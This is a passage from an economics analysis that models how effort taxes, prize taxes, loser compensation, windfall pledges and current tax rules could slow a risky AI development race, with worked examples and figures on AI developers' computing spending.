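A tax on all research makes the discovery itself safer when danger grows faster than safety spending can contain it, or when there are more firms than the critical number. With few firms, or with a technology that larger budgets make safer, the tax makes the discovery more dangerous, though the delay may still make the tax worthwhile. In the fixed-budget race with one firm, the tax raises the risk from 3.9% to 5.3% but postpones the discovery by about two and a half years. The discovery would be safer with the tax if outside researchers found ways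 to cut the risk by more than about a quarter in that time and the firm did not speed up in response. In Gan's race, one year of safety research cuts the risk by more than that.

In both examples, risk is lower when safety work is exempt than when everything is taxed, so the objections to an exemption are practical. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on a better product. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably prevents some accidents and also gains customers, so competition already encourages that kind of work. The paper argues that companies neglect research into catastrophes that have not happened yet, so a narrow exemption for such research would cost less and reward less work that developers would do anyway.

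Exempting safety work from the tax would still reduce the risk if developers falsely labelled some of their computing. Suppose developers in the last table could pass off half of their performance computing as safety work, so that the 100% tax on it was really 50%. The chance of disaster would be 9.2% if θ is 0.5 and 8.5% if θ is 1.5. Both figures are lower than under a tax on all computing power, although the government would collect much less money. If developers could pass off all of their performance computing as safety work, the exemption would leave the risk at 9.8%, which is worse than under a tax on all computing power if θ is 1.5.

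Exempting safety work from the tax only keeps its price the same, and developers may already have been doing too little of it. They ignore much of the harm that a catastrophe would do to others, and rivals benefit from their safety findings. A subsidy, such as a tax credit or free computing power for safety research, addresses both problems.

A subsidy that produces new safety methods may reduce risk less than expected without a tax on speed, since labs in Gan's race go faster when their work becomes safer. In the fixed-budget race with four firms, if a breakthrough halves the chance of catastrophe for any given division of research, each firm raises the share it spends on speed from 47% to 67%, and the risk stays at 11.1%. In Jensen and colleagues' model, changes in developers' behaviour would offset only part of the benefit. If θ is 0.5 and a breakthrough doubles each developer's odds of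 avoiding disaster, the overall risk falls from 9.8% to 6.3%, compared with 5.1% if nobody changed behaviour.

With the 100% tax on speed, the four firms no longer cancel out the breakthrough's whole benefit, and the risk falls from 8.2% to 7.5%. But they still use most of the possible benefit to go faster. To preserve more of it for safety, a government would have to raise the tax as safety methods improved, or require firms to devote a minimum share of their research to safety.

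## Would taxing the winner's prize work better than taxing effort?

Both of those remedies require the government to measure what a firm's researchers are doing. A tax on the winner's prize avoids this, because the government waits until somebody wins and then takes a share.

### The same speed from either tax

In the two-firm example, a 171% effort tax multiplies the cost of research by 2.71. Dividing the prize by 2.71 would change the balance between cost and reward in exactly the same way. That leaves the winner with 37% of the prize, so the equivalent prize tax is 63%. For any effort tax *t*, the prize tax that produces the same speed is

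*z* = *t*/(1 + *t*).

Either tax lowers each firm's success rate from 0.696 to the planner's 0.270. In expected present value, the effort tax raises 19.5 million dollars and leaves the two firms with 53.5 million between them, while the prize tax raises 53.3 million and leaves them with 19.7 million. Firms would therefore have good reason to lobby for the effort tax, and a finance ministry would have good reason to lobby for the prize tax.

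The two taxes differ only in their units, so a prize tax has the same faults as an effort tax. In the earlier choice between a quick method and a careful one, a 50% prize tax favours the quick method as much as a 100% effort tax. A prize tax above about 71% would lead even a firm with no rival to choose the quick method.

Rasmusen (1987) found the same equivalence in a labour market in *Excessive Productive Search*, a draft he later abandoned. Workers search for a limited number of good jobs, and each worker who takes one makes the search longer for the rest. The government can tax people when they take a good job or tax them for every year they search. If taking a job does 10,000 dollars of harm to other searchers, the right job tax is 10,000 dollars. If a searcher finds 0.5 jobs a year on average, the right search tax is 5,000 dollars a year, which is the harm the searcher is expected to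 cause in that year.

Shortening patents reduces the winner's prize, as a tax would. If a patent earns the same profit every year for 20 years and the discount rate is 10%, cutting its life to just under four years reduces its value by 63%. The government collects no revenue, but customers get competitive prices 16 years sooner. That makes the discovery worth more to society, so the ideal cut is somewhat smaller.

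### Where the two taxes part

The equivalence fails if firms can deduct their research costs. Suppose the government taxes profits at 63% and refunds 63% of research spending, to losers as well as winners. It in effect takes a 63% stake in both firms. The prize and the cost of research shrink in the same proportion, so each firm still chooses an effort of 0.696, the same as without the tax.

The more of their research costs firms can deduct, the less a profit tax slows them. With no deductions, a 25% profit tax slows firms as much as a 33% effort tax would. If they can deduct half of their research costs, it is equivalent to a 17% effort tax, and if they can deduct everything, it is equivalent to no effort tax.

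Deductions are also worth more to established companies than to start-ups. An established company can deduct the cost of a failed project from profits on its other products, but a start-up may have no other profits. If a 63% profit tax lets an established company deduct all its costs and a start-up none, the company chooses a success rate of 0.58 and the start-up chooses 0.30. The company then wins about two thirds of the time, even though the two are equally good at research.

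Prestige and power are hard to tax. If they make up half of what a firm wants from winning, taking all of the money still leaves half the prize, and each firm chooses 0.36 instead of 0.27. The tax still removes 92% of the waste in this race. The untaxed half would be a much bigger problem if the discovery were so dangerous that the planner wanted research to stop, because no tax on money would stop firms that were racing for power. A high enough effort tax could stop them, because it raises the cost of research whatever the firm's reason for wanting to win.

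With free entry, a prize tax is better than an effort tax at keeping firms out, even though losers pay the effort tax and not the prize tax. The prize tax makes a place in the race worth much less, while a laboratory costs as much as before. In the earlier example, where each laboratory cost 5 million dollars to set up, ten firms still entered under the effort tax.

| Policy | Firms that enter | Success rate of each | Net value |
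|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Effort tax of 171% on yearly costs | 10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Prize tax of 63% | 3 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Prize tax of 71% | 2 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Planner | 2 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

A 71% prize tax alone does better than either the effort tax or the entry fee could alone. An effort tax would match it only if it also applied to the cost of setting up the laboratory, because it would then raise every cost by the same proportion.

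The last difference is that a firm pays an effort tax as it spends, but has to guess what the prize tax will be when it wins. If firms think there is an even chance that a later government will repeal the 63% tax, they respond as if it were 32% and choose a success rate of 0.48. The government can't offset this by doubling the rate, because the rate would then exceed 100%.

Firms may also fear that the government will raise the rate after the discovery, when taking more of the prize can no longer delay it. A government short of money will be tempted to do this. If firms see an even chance that the government will confiscate the whole prize, their success rate falls to 0.14, and the expected wait rises from 1.9 years to 3.5.

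### Making the winner compensate the loser

A third approach leaves the whole prize with the firms. Dale Mortensen worked it out for marriages and jobs as well as for races. In *The Matching Process as a Noncooperative Bargaining Game* (1982), he recalled his earlier result that couples separate too often if partners can leave for someone better without paying compensation, because the one who leaves ignores what the other loses. If the one who leaves has to compensate the other for that loss, couples separate only when doing so leaves the two better off in total.

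In another 1982 paper, on "mating, racing, and related games", he applied the idea to races. The winner pays each loser what its place in the race was worth. For two firms, with *W* again standing for the value of a place, the proof takes three lines:

1. Each firm is as likely to receive the payment as to make it, so the payments cancel out in advance and the two places together are worth what the whole race is worth.
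2. Winning brings a firm *V* − *W* and costs it a place worth *W*, so it adds speed until *V* − 2*W* = *h*.
3. The planner's rule is *S* − 2*W* = *h*, so if *S* equals *V*, both firms choose the planner's speed.

In the running example, the winner pays the loser 0.365 of the prize, or 36.5 million dollars, and keeps 63.5 million. Losing no longer costs a firm anything, so neither firm has a reason to rush just to avoid losing. The next table compares the three policies, which all produce a success rate of 0.270 and a total value of 73 million.

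| Policy | Winner keeps (millions) | Loser receives (millions) | Value of each firm's place (millions) | Expected revenue (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort tax of 171% | 100 | 0 | 26.7 | 19.5 |
| Prize tax of 63% | 36.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 53.3 |
| Winner compensates loser | 63.5 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 0 |

An untaxed place is worth 30.4 million, so compensation is the only one of the three that leaves both firms better off without a refund. The firms might agree to it voluntarily.

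Doraszelski found a range of payoffs for the winner and loser that lead firms to choose the planner's speed in his version of the race, where the prize is 0.23. For example, the winner can get 0.11 and the loser nothing, or the winner can get about 0.16 and the loser 0.07. The more the loser gets, the more the winner has to get. He suggested that looser patent protection could help produce these payoffs by letting the loser earn something from a copy.

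Compensating losers makes losing attractive, which is a serious weakness when anyone can enter. If each laboratory cost 5 million dollars, firms would keep joining until there were 18, compared with ten without any policy, and the cost of their laboratories would use up the entire value of the race. The rule therefore needs a closed list of participants or an entry fee.

Compensation also corrects only for the harm that firms do to one another. If the discovery were worth 5.5 times as much to society as to the winner, untaxed firms would already be working at the right speed, and compensation would make them too slow.

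### A contest with a tax on unfriendly AI

The earlier effort taxes on AI developers who might cause a catastrophe are simple to convert into prize taxes, as long as the developers race for money. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, a 29% prize tax would replace the 41% effort tax. If the discovery is not worth having, a 100% prize tax ends the search.

Economists have also modelled the AI race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only one can win. They have used this model to recommend that governments tax AI and commission it. In the model, each team tries to maximise its chance of winning and spends as much as it can without expecting a loss. Only the team that can afford to spend the most takes part.

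Suppose the prize is 100 million dollars and each unit of research costs 2 million. A team that buys *x* units has a 0.8*x*/(10 + *x*) chance of success. It buys 30 units for 60 million, which gives it a 60% chance and an expected profit of zero. A 50% tax on the prize cuts its research to 10 units and its chance to 40%, and a 75% tax cuts its research to zero.

The contest model supports the claim that a tax reduces research, but not the claim that it makes AI friendlier. The proposed rate is low for a friendly AI and high for an unfriendly one, which would be a sensible incentive if teams could choose how friendly to make their systems. In this model they can't, so the tax only makes success of any kind less likely. The tax would also be impossible to collect if an unfriendly AI did so much damage that no tax authority survived.

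The case for public procurement is weaker still. Governments would buy useful but less powerful systems, which amounts to a second prize. In the contest, a second prize raises spending and makes the dominant AI more likely, so it counteracts the tax. The contest also has no planner, so it can't be used to work out how high the tax should be. If teams could deduct their research costs in full, the tax would have no effect here either, because a team that breaks even before a tax on profits still breaks even after it.

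### Pledging the windfall

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which AI developers promise in advance to give away much of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the model in which teams give up speed for safety.

In the earlier example from that model, a leader 0.3 units ahead chose a safety level of 0.6, and each team valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. Suppose both teams pledge half the prize to causes they value at 50 cents on the dollar, whichever team gives the money. Winning safely is then worth 0.75 to a team instead of 1, while a rival's safe victory is still worth 0.5. Because the gap between winning and losing is smaller, the leader can raise its safety to 0.9 before the runner-up would want to overtake it, and the chance of disaster falls from 40% to 10%. Both teams are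 better off, even though the winner gives away half the prize.

The result depends on how much the teams value the causes. If they place no value on them, the clause is just a 50% prize tax, and safety stays at 0.6. This is because the model assumes that a team benefits from a rival's safe victory in proportion to what the rival keeps, so a tax makes winning and losing less attractive by the same percentage. That assumption seems wrong for some benefits. For example, if the winner's AI leads to better medicines, a losing developer's staff get them whether or not the winner pays tax. If the loser's benefit did not shrink, a plain 25% prize tax would also raise safety to 0.9.

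The model's other main result is about when firms would sign a pledge. In the standard case, two firms that don't yet know who is ahead both gain from pledging the entire windfall if a donated dollar is worth at least 60 cents to them. More competitors make the race more dangerous, so firms would accept causes they like less. If two firms already know who is ahead, they can always find a pledge that suits both as long as a donated dollar is worth at least 50 cents to them, unless the leader would have been completely safe anyway.

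The clause would take effect only once every competitor had signed, so that no firm could leave the promise to others. This protects each signatory, but it lets a single firm block the arrangement by refusing to sign. A tax would not need the firms' agreement. The model also assumes that the winner pays what it promised.

### Sharing the prize when everyone shares the catastrophe

Tan makes the strongest case for changing the prize. Two players, which could be countries, are each able to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, each player loses *D*, whoever deployed it. The loser of the race gets a share *s* of the prize. Going first is therefore worth

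(1 − *s*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and letting the rival go first is worth

*s*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between them. A player prefers to go first whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*s*)π), however large *D* is.

Suppose deployment costs 10 billion dollars, the system is safe with 80% probability and the winner takes everything. The table gives the prize, in billions, at which each condition is met.

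| Loss to each player in a catastrophe | Going first beats going second | Going first is worth more than nothing | The two players together gain | Loser's share that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 | 49% |

Tan calls the gap between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". Players in this region deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so, and a worse catastrophe makes the region wider. He concludes that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

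Giving the loser 40% of the prize raises the first threshold from 12.5 billion to 62.5 billion, the level at which deployment benefits the two players together. An ordinary prize tax would have to be 80% to do the same, because it only takes from the winner, while sharing also adds to what a player gets by waiting. The 40% share is also a version of Mortensen's rule, because at a prize of 62.5 billion it gives the loser 20 billion on average, which equals the loser's expected loss from a catastrophe.

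Tan's alternative is a liability of twice *D*, here 200 billion dollars. He admits that no developer could post twice *D* when *D* is the cost of global ruin. But his calculation overstates the deposit needed, because it assumes that a developer pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe. He proposes that a developer forfeit the deposit whenever it deploys without a safety certificate. If the forfeit is certain, 40 billion dollars is enough to deter a developer from doing so.

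*D* cancels because Tan assumes that if a player holds back, its rival deploys at once with the same chance of catastrophe. Consider a prize of 20 billion and a loss of 100 billion. A player that goes first can expect to lose 14 billion, and one that lets its rival go first can expect to lose 20 billion. If neither deploys, neither loses anything. A player will therefore rush if it expects its rival to deploy, but fear of the catastrophe will make it wait if it expects its rival to wait. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which such mutual restraint is stable. He replies that their model describes players who have not started racing, while in his the rival is already accelerating. That may be a fair description of AI, but Tan assumes it rather than proving it.

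A prize tax would still help in this case. At a rate of 37.5% or more, going first would be no better than going second, so a player would have no reason to rush even if it expected its rival to deploy.

The result also changes if waiting makes deployment safer. Tan assumes that safety improves with time, but he compares going first and going second on the same date, so a player that waits gains no safety. Suppose that holding back delays deployment long enough to raise the chance of a safe outcome from 80% to 85%. The size of the catastrophe then matters again, because the first threshold rises from 12.5 billion to 18.75 billion if *D* is 100 billion, and to 75 billion if *D* is 1,000 billion. Tan shows that a larger catastrophe instead lowers the threshold if a player thinks its rival is more careless. If the player puts its rival's chance of a safe outcome at 75%, the threshold falls to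 6.25 billion when *D* is 100 billion, and when *D* is 1,000 billion the player would deploy even without a prize.

Sharing the prize too evenly can cause excess delay. At a share of 50%, the loser gets as much as the winner and doesn't pay for deployment, so each player waits for the other to deploy, even if the system is safe and valuable. Tan regards some excess delay as a useful margin for error, because losing time is less bad than ruin. That is reasonable when the danger is large, but it would be a serious mistake if the danger were small.

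The harder problem is that the prize Tan has in mind is mostly power, a "decisive strategic dominance" over the loser. If money were only a fifth of the prize, giving all of it to the loser would raise the threshold from 12.5 billion to about 21 billion, far short of 62.5 billion. A winner with that much power could also refuse to pay. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* also mentions that a developer with enormous profits might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. An effort tax avoids that risk, because the government collects it before anyone has won.

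## What would be taxed in AI, and how do present tax rules treat it?

To collect a tax while the race is still on, a government has to measure research effort as it happens. In the patent race models, effort is a single number that the government can see, but in AI it is a mixture of chips, electricity, engineers and, increasingly, AI systems that do the engineers' work. The same chips can also switch between training a new AI model and answering customers within a day.

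### Where the money goes

Few developers publish a breakdown of their spending. The research group Epoch AI found enough data on three of them, shown here in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
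| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Research as a share of computing | 60% | 79% | 95% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

Anthropic's application to sell shares has since provided firmer numbers. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). Most of the computing went to research, and less than a third served customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts the bill for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. If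 spending kept growing fourfold each year, a fixed fee that was a heavy expense in one year would be a small one two years later, whereas a percentage tax would rise with spending.

Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research. This looks reasonable given Anthropic's figures, although "research" in Anthropic's accounts also includes safety work.

### Spending, computing power or staff?

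Reported research spending is the closest match to effort in the models, because it covers everything a developer pays for. Companies already report it to shareholders and tax authorities, but their figures are hard to compare. A developer that rents chips records the cost as it uses them, while one that buys chips spreads the price over several years. A developer inside a larger company may pay whatever its parent charges for computing, and under an effort tax the parent would charge very little. Developers could also train models on customers' conversations and record the work as customer service. Because research earns tax relief, tax inspectors have long experience with companies that overstate their research, but much less with companies that understate it.

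Computing power is harder to hide. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public track how developers allocate it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this could work. Each company would log every job, including its chip-hours, who ran it and which model and data it used. It would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals. In their illustration, a company that slows down cuts capability research from 66% of its computing power to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. They think determined cheating could defeat this basic method, but stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

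Research computing is difficult to separate from customer use because AI agents that do research use chips in much the same way as agents that work for customers. AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A developer could pass some of this research off as customer use. Taxing only each model's final training run would be simpler, but Epoch AI found that these runs make up a small share of research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

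A tax on computing power also misses progress that needs little of it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computing power used to develop 36 improvements in training methods, and concluded that caps on computing power alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that some kinds of training add more capability per unit of computing power than others. A tax per chip-hour would push developers towards those kinds of training.

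For safety, though, computing power has an advantage as a tax base, because a tax on it would fall mostly on capability research even without an exemption for safety work. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in the same July week. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that this share does not measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model.

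Staff are the easiest to count, and governments already tax payrolls. But head count is quickly becoming a poor guide to research effort. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic's AI, Claude, was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. "Leads" means that the AI does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. The share was under 1% in February, according to IT之家. A tax on researchers would encourage developers to hand the remaining work to AI sooner, even if the tax were meant to improve safety. Developers could also avoid the tax by renaming researchers as product engineers.

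Taxing only one input weakens the tax, because developers can use more of the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing^0.45.

If a developer uses the cheapest mix of labour and computing, the cost of a given rate of progress is proportional to (price of labour)^0.55 × (price of computing)^0.45. A 41% tax on computing, the rate calculated earlier for a 5% chance of catastrophe, therefore raises that cost by about 17% (1.41^0.45 ≈ 1.17).

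| Tax base | Rise in the cost of progress from a 41% tax | Tax needed to raise the cost by 41% |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing only | 17% | 115% |
| Research staff only | 21% | 87% |
| Both | 41% | 41% |

This treats all labour as human. AI labour runs on chips, so as AI does more of the work, a tax on computing covers more of the research and a tax on staff covers less. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from extra computing. Tadepalli argues that the true share is larger and that this favours rules that restrict research computing. Computing power looks like the best single tax base, but taxing research salaries as well would make it harder for companies to avoid the tax by hiring more researchers.

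### What the tax code does now

Present rules mostly make research cheaper, in line with the case for subsidies discussed earlier. In the United States, companies can deduct research costs from their taxable profits. Until 2022 they could deduct the full cost at once, but a change in the law then made them spread domestic research costs over five years. SIEPR's *Bad breaks*, a policy brief from Stanford University, says this significantly weakened the country's largest tax incentive for innovation. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, but companies still have to spread the cost of foreign research over fifteen years.

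The US also has a research credit, which companies subtract from the tax they owe. The simplified version is 14% of this year's qualifying research spending above half the average of the previous three years. Wages and rented computers can qualify, but bought chips do not. Two developers with equal computing power can therefore receive different credits if one rents its chips and the other buys them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some developers mainly rent theirs.

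The credit is worth less than its 14% rate. An extra dollar of research earns 14 cents this year, but it also raises the average used to calculate the credit for the next three years, which reduces those credits by 7 cents in total. At a discount rate of 10%, the net gain is about 8 cents before tax.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compares such rules using an implied subsidy rate. This is the proportion by which tax relief lowers the pre-tax income that an extra unit of research must earn to break even. An immediate deduction alone has a rate of zero, because it only cancels the effect of the tax on profits. Applying the OECD's method to the simplified US credit gives about 8%. Britain's main credit, which is 20% of spending and is itself taxable, has a rate of 20%. France gives a tax-free credit of 30% on the first €100 million of spending and 5% above that, so its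 implied subsidy rate is 40% up to the threshold and about 7% beyond it. The French credit is far more generous than the American one for most companies, but a developer with a budget in the billions would get slightly less relief on additional spending in France than in the United States.

### One developer's bill

Suppose a profitable US developer spends $4.1 billion on research computing in one year, which is Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic in 2025. Suppose also that it rents all of its chips in the United States, that all of the spending qualifies for the research tax credit, and that it spent an average of $1 billion a year over the previous three years.

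| Rule | Effect on the developer (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Deducting the cost at once instead of over five years | saves 176 |
| Research credit, net of the deductions it replaces | saves 398 |
| Effort tax of 41% | pays 1,681 |
| Effort tax of 41%, if deductible from profits | pays 1,328 |

The immediate deduction cuts the developer's tax bill for the year by $861 million at the 21% federal rate. Most of that saving is only a change in timing, because the developer would have received the same deductions eventually. Getting them sooner is worth $176 million at a 10% discount rate.

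The effort tax should be deductible if the aim is to match the model. The profits tax already takes 21% of the prize, so a 41% effort tax that isn't deductible would slow firms as much as a deductible 52% tax. The research credit has the opposite effect. With the credit in place, a deductible effort tax would have to be about 49% to make research 41% more expensive. Repealing the credit for the taxed research would be simpler than subsidizing and taxing the same work.

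Developers would have a strong incentive to relabel their research spending. A developer that booked $100 million of research as customer service would save $41 million in effort tax and lose at most $14 million in credit.

A company that makes a loss for the whole year would also owe an effort tax at once, but has to carry its deductions and most of its credits forward to a profitable year. The tax would therefore strain the cash flow of an independent developer more than that of one owned by a profitable technology company. Anthropic, an independent developer, made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $17 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

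### Credits for safety and taxes on use

Most current proposals for taxing AI are not meant to slow research. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a credit for AI safety research, incentives for consumers to buy secure AI products, and the recapture of tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. They argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable "without making capability research unprofitable". A tax on research effort would deliberately make capability research more expensive.

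Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. At Anthropic, the July figures imply that this ratio is at most about 16 to 1 in computing power, and probably lower in total effort.

Recapture alone would deter little if the danger is a catastrophe. If the developer above had to return its $398 million credit after a catastrophe that had a 5% chance of happening, its expected cost would be about $20 million, or half a percent of its research budget. Recapture makes more sense for smaller failures. An earlier draft, as TaxProf Blog described it, also included surcharges for preventable harm, such as harm to critical infrastructure. These surcharges could cost a developer more than its past tax benefits.

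The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a 25% credit for AI security research and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year and publish its findings, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). If 6% of the example developer's budget qualified, the credit would be worth about $62 million. Publication would let rivals use the results, which is a good reason to subsidize the research. The spending condition is less sensible, because a company that did an unusually large amount of safety work one year could get nothing the next.

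Token taxes fall on the use of AI. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and developers commonly charge customers by the token. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a percentage surcharge on these bills, mainly to replace revenue that governments could lose if AI takes over people's jobs. Cloud companies would check the token counts, and the money would go to the country where customers use the AI. Businesses that use AI to supply other businesses would be exempt, to avoid discouraging investment in AI.

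A token tax could still slow a race by shrinking the prize. Suppose a developer keeps 40% of its revenue after paying to serve customers, as Anthropic reportedly did in 2025. If it absorbed a 10% surcharge on all its sales, it would lose a quarter of that margin, which in the running example would slow firms as much as a 33% effort tax. The real effect would be much smaller, because of the exemption and because customers would pay part of the surcharge. In the short run, a token tax might speed up research, since serving customers would become less profitable and developers could shift chips to research.

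Irwin and colleagues also consider a FLOP tax, which would apply to every calculation a chip performs. They rate its risk to innovation as high and that of a token tax as low. For a government that wants to slow research, this is a reason to prefer the FLOP tax, though it would also apply to calculations used for customer service unless the government exempted them.

Other American measures are less like a tax on research effort. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, that would start a public wealth fund. Like an entry fee, it wouldn't change the cost of further research, although investors might fear a second tax. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. It raises the cost of computing in general, so a developer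 can't reduce the tax by moving chips from research to serving customers.

### Restraints that depend on agreement

The most prominent attempts to restrain AI developers in 2026 have relied on agreements. Gan explains that in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

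Gan estimated the effect of such audits if they led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. In Gan's most dangerous scenario, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%, because labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. If the labs also kept to a common speed, the probability would be 4%. A safety rule can therefore lose much of its benefit when it leaves the reward for speed unchanged.

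On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on AI capability. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected that using it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

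An effort tax avoids part of this problem because it applies to research regardless of which ability the research improves. But it doesn't guarantee that developers will stop at any particular point. The earlier argument for capping technology that becomes dangerous suddenly is therefore also an argument for a capability limit, if someone could measure capability and enforce the limit.

Agreements also create legal risks. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman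 had said that safety work need not wait for one. Gan notes that under US guidance, qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting are judged case by case, and that limits on research speed differ from agreements on prices or output. Developers could argue these points in court, but they might still lose.

Under a tax, each developer decides how much research is still worth paying for, without consulting its rivals or trusting their promises. Obeying a tax law is not a conspiracy under US antitrust law, which also generally allows competitors to lobby for a law together. A tax could also suit developers that would accept a slower race but refuse to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will slow its research only as part of an industry-wide effort.

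A tax needs agreement in a legislature, and across borders if foreign developers are in the race. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other laws can need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. But reconciliation excludes measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to another purpose. A 41% tax that raised over a billion dollars a year from a single developer would have a good chance of qualifying. A tax high enough to stop the research would raise almost nothing, so it might have to pass as an ordinary law.
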